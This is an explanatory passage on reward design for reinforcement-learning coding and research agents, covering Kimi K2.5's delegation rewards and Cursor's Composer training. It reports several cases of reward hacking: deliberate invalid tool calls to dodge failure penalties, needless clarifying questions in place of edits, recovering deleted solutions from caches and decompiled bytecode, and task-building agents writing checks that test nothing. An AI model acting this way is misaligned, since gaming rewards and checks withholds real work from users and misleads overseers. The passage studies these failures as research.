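Zhang and colleagues kept the outcome reward for CodeWorld and changed how often the agent attempted each task. They limited unsolved tasks to about a quarter of attempts and gave most of the rest to tasks the agent solved occasionally. After 25 updates, the agent passed 42.9% of the tests on a separate benchmark of software features, compared with 39.8% with random task selection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. With random selection, the agent solved 33 tasks for the first time, compared with 15 under the new method.

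## Production agents: what developers report about their own rewards

Most of the controlled comparisons used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor, which develops a coding tool, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5. Both companies have described the rewards they used and some of the ways training went wrong. Their accounts are good evidence that a failure happens in large agents that people use, but poor evidence about which reward is better, because the companies rarely publish two runs that differ only in the reward.

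### Paying an agent to delegate

Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among helper agents that work in parallel. An orchestrator agent decides how many helpers to start and what each should do. Moonshot's Kimi site lists limits of 100 helpers and 1,500 steps.

According to the *Kimi K2.5* technical report (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The helpers were fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the trainer treated their results like tool outputs. This simplifies credit assignment because training adjusts only one agent. The orchestrator can still lose credit for a good plan when a helper makes a mistake.

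Moonshot describes two ways in which an orchestrator can fail to learn useful delegation. In "serial collapse", it does all the work itself. If it earns reward for starting helpers, it may instead start many of them without dividing the work sensibly, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The reward has a part for each problem:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_parallel rewards starting helpers, r_finish is the rate at which helpers finish their subtasks, and r_perf scores the result of the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

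For example, suppose a user asks for the opening years of 20 museums. Moonshot doesn't give exact formulas for the first two scores, so assume that r_parallel is the number of helpers divided by ten, that r_finish is 0 without helpers, and that the weights start at 0.2.

| Attempt | Starting helpers only | Both added rewards | Weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works alone and runs out of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
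| B: starts 10 helpers with vague tasks, 2 finish | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 |
| C: gives 5 helpers 4 museums each, all finish, one year is wrong | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D: same as C, but every year is right | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1 |

With a reward only for starting helpers, the pointless delegation in B scores higher than the sensible attempt in C. Adding the finish rate reverses their order, although B still scores higher than working alone. An orchestrator could still exploit the finish rate by giving ten helpers trivial tasks that they all finish, which would earn 0.40, more than C. Lowering the weights to zero, as in the video-editing experiment, eventually removes the reward for such tricks.

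How smoothly this works depends on how the trainer computes advantages. Moonshot subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group with only the failed attempts A, B and C, the advantages are −0.18, +0.06 and +0.12 when both weights are 0.2, and one-tenth of that when the weights are 0.02. With GRPO's division, they would be −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93 in both cases, so the added rewards would affect such groups just as strongly until the weights reached exactly zero. The video-editing agents avoided this problem because their trainer applied the weight after normalising. Cursor omits the division for a similar reason. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that dividing greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the rollouts in a group are equally correct.

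### Counting only the slowest helper

Moonshot also limited how long the agents could work, using a measure it calls critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

If looking up one museum takes three steps, a single agent needs 60 steps to look up 20 museums and one more to write the answer. An orchestrator that gives five helpers four museums each uses one step to start them, waits 12 steps while they search, and writes the answer in one more. That makes 14 critical steps, although the agents take 62 steps in total. If one helper gets 16 museums and the others get one each, the number of critical steps rises to 50.

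The measure therefore favours an even division of work, but it doesn't account for the steps that extra helpers add to the total. Ten more helpers repeating the same searches would raise the total from 62 to 182 and leave the critical steps at 14.

### What the delegation results establish

On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with helpers. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0% with helpers, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. A single agent that discarded its history whenever the text grew too long scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so keeping each agent's text short may explain much of the gain on that benchmark.

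These figures compare an agent that has helpers with one that doesn't, so they don't show what the added rewards contributed. Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, which encourages delegation even under an outcome reward. Accuracy and the number of helpers working at once both rose during training, but the published curves don't show the reward weights, so it's unclear whether delegation kept growing after the reward for it ended.

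The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot disclosed too little about its optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce the method. It also describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup, whereas Moonshot calls it a reward for starting helpers. A speedup reward would be harder to exploit, because pointless helpers don't save time.

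*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test of several models as orchestrators, suggests that Kimi K2.5 may delegate more than is useful. Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Any excess delegation could be a leftover effect of the reward for starting helpers or could reflect how the model plans, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

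### Rewards for working quickly

Both companies also reward agents for using less computation. Moonshot found that models trained under a strict token budget often failed to benefit from a larger budget later. It therefore alternates between a phase where the agent can write up to the maximum length and a phase where the budget applies to problems the agent already solves often enough. On those problems, a correct answer that exceeds the budget gets no reward.

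For example, if the budget is 10,000 tokens and the threshold is 60%, a correct 14,000-token answer in the limited phase earns 0 when 75% of the attempts at the problem succeed and 1 when only 50% do. Moonshot tested this method on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and reports that the model used 25% to 30% fewer tokens with almost no loss of performance. This is closer to a controlled result than anything Moonshot has published about delegation.

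Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows more slowly as a rollout gets longer:

penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2.0 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 102 adds only 0.30. The agent therefore has a much stronger incentive to finish an easy task quickly than to cut a long one short. Cursor found that training with the penalty led the agent to make several tool calls at once.

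Composer 2 also had rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times the terminal was the only tool it used. Cursor occasionally added rewards when it noticed such habits, but it doesn't explain what caused them. The length penalty is one possible cause of the comments, since it weights kinds of text differently, and an agent could reduce the penalty by moving its reasoning into text with a lower weight.

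Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The gain also reflects further training on code before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

### Broken calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing the new version. The short cycle keeps the data close to what the current policy would produce.

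In one failure, Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so these attempts never received a negative reward. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an agent with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6 when it attempts the task, and it can avoid that penalty by making an invalid call.

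Training could produce this behaviour without the model planning it, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke the calls deliberately. Discarded examples don't change the model, but failed attempts with valid calls make those calls less likely on similar tasks. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then earn −1, so trying would be the better choice. Pu and colleagues' rule for crashes in AppWorld guards against the same loophole.

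In the other failure, the model learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward came from its edits and asking avoided a penalty. If a kept edit earns 1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the user's request is clear.

Some questions are useful, so Cursor couldn't penalise them all. But its reward kept favouring fewer edits, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply without intervention. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. They don't publish the new formula, so other developers can't copy it.

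The developers argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to hide, because users who want to get something done will object. But users can object only to faults they notice. They may accept code with a subtle error, and monitoring, rather than user objections, revealed the decline in edits.

In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, training Composer 1.5 this way made its edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%, and cut response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error. The first two measures may also be close to what the reward measured, so they could improve even if the code didn't get better in other ways. The tests suggest that the whole process helped, but they don't show which parts of the reward were responsible.

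Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result. Feedback from real use would then be closer to an outcome reward.

### Correcting one turn in a long rollout

Composer 2 gave the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries it used to continue a task when the text became too long. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a weakness of relying on the final reward. A rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a single call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the result. Composer 2.5 therefore received an additional signal at selected turns:

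1. The trainer takes a message that could have been better, such as the call to the missing tool.
2. It inserts a short hint at that point, for example a reminder of which tools are available.
3. It computes the model's probabilities with the hint, which make the wrong tool less likely.
4. It moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these, for that turn only.

Cursor keeps the reward for the whole rollout. Its method is a more limited form of self-distillation, which badly damaged the video-editing agent when the teacher saw a suggested action at every turn. A reminder of the available tools also repeats something the agent should already know, so the agent can learn to make the same choice without it. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication, but it doesn't compare results with and without them.

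### Faults in automatically built tasks

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of them, the agent had to rebuild a feature that another agent had removed from a project. As in CodeWorld, leftover files revealed parts of the solution. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a type-checking cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents.

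Shortcuts can also appear before training starts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team had agents turn real software fixes into training tasks, each with a script that should fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. Some agents took shortcuts and wrote scripts that didn't really check the program. An outcome reward based on such a script would have been wrong from the first rollout. The team filtered out these scripts automatically and trained a separate model to build better tasks.
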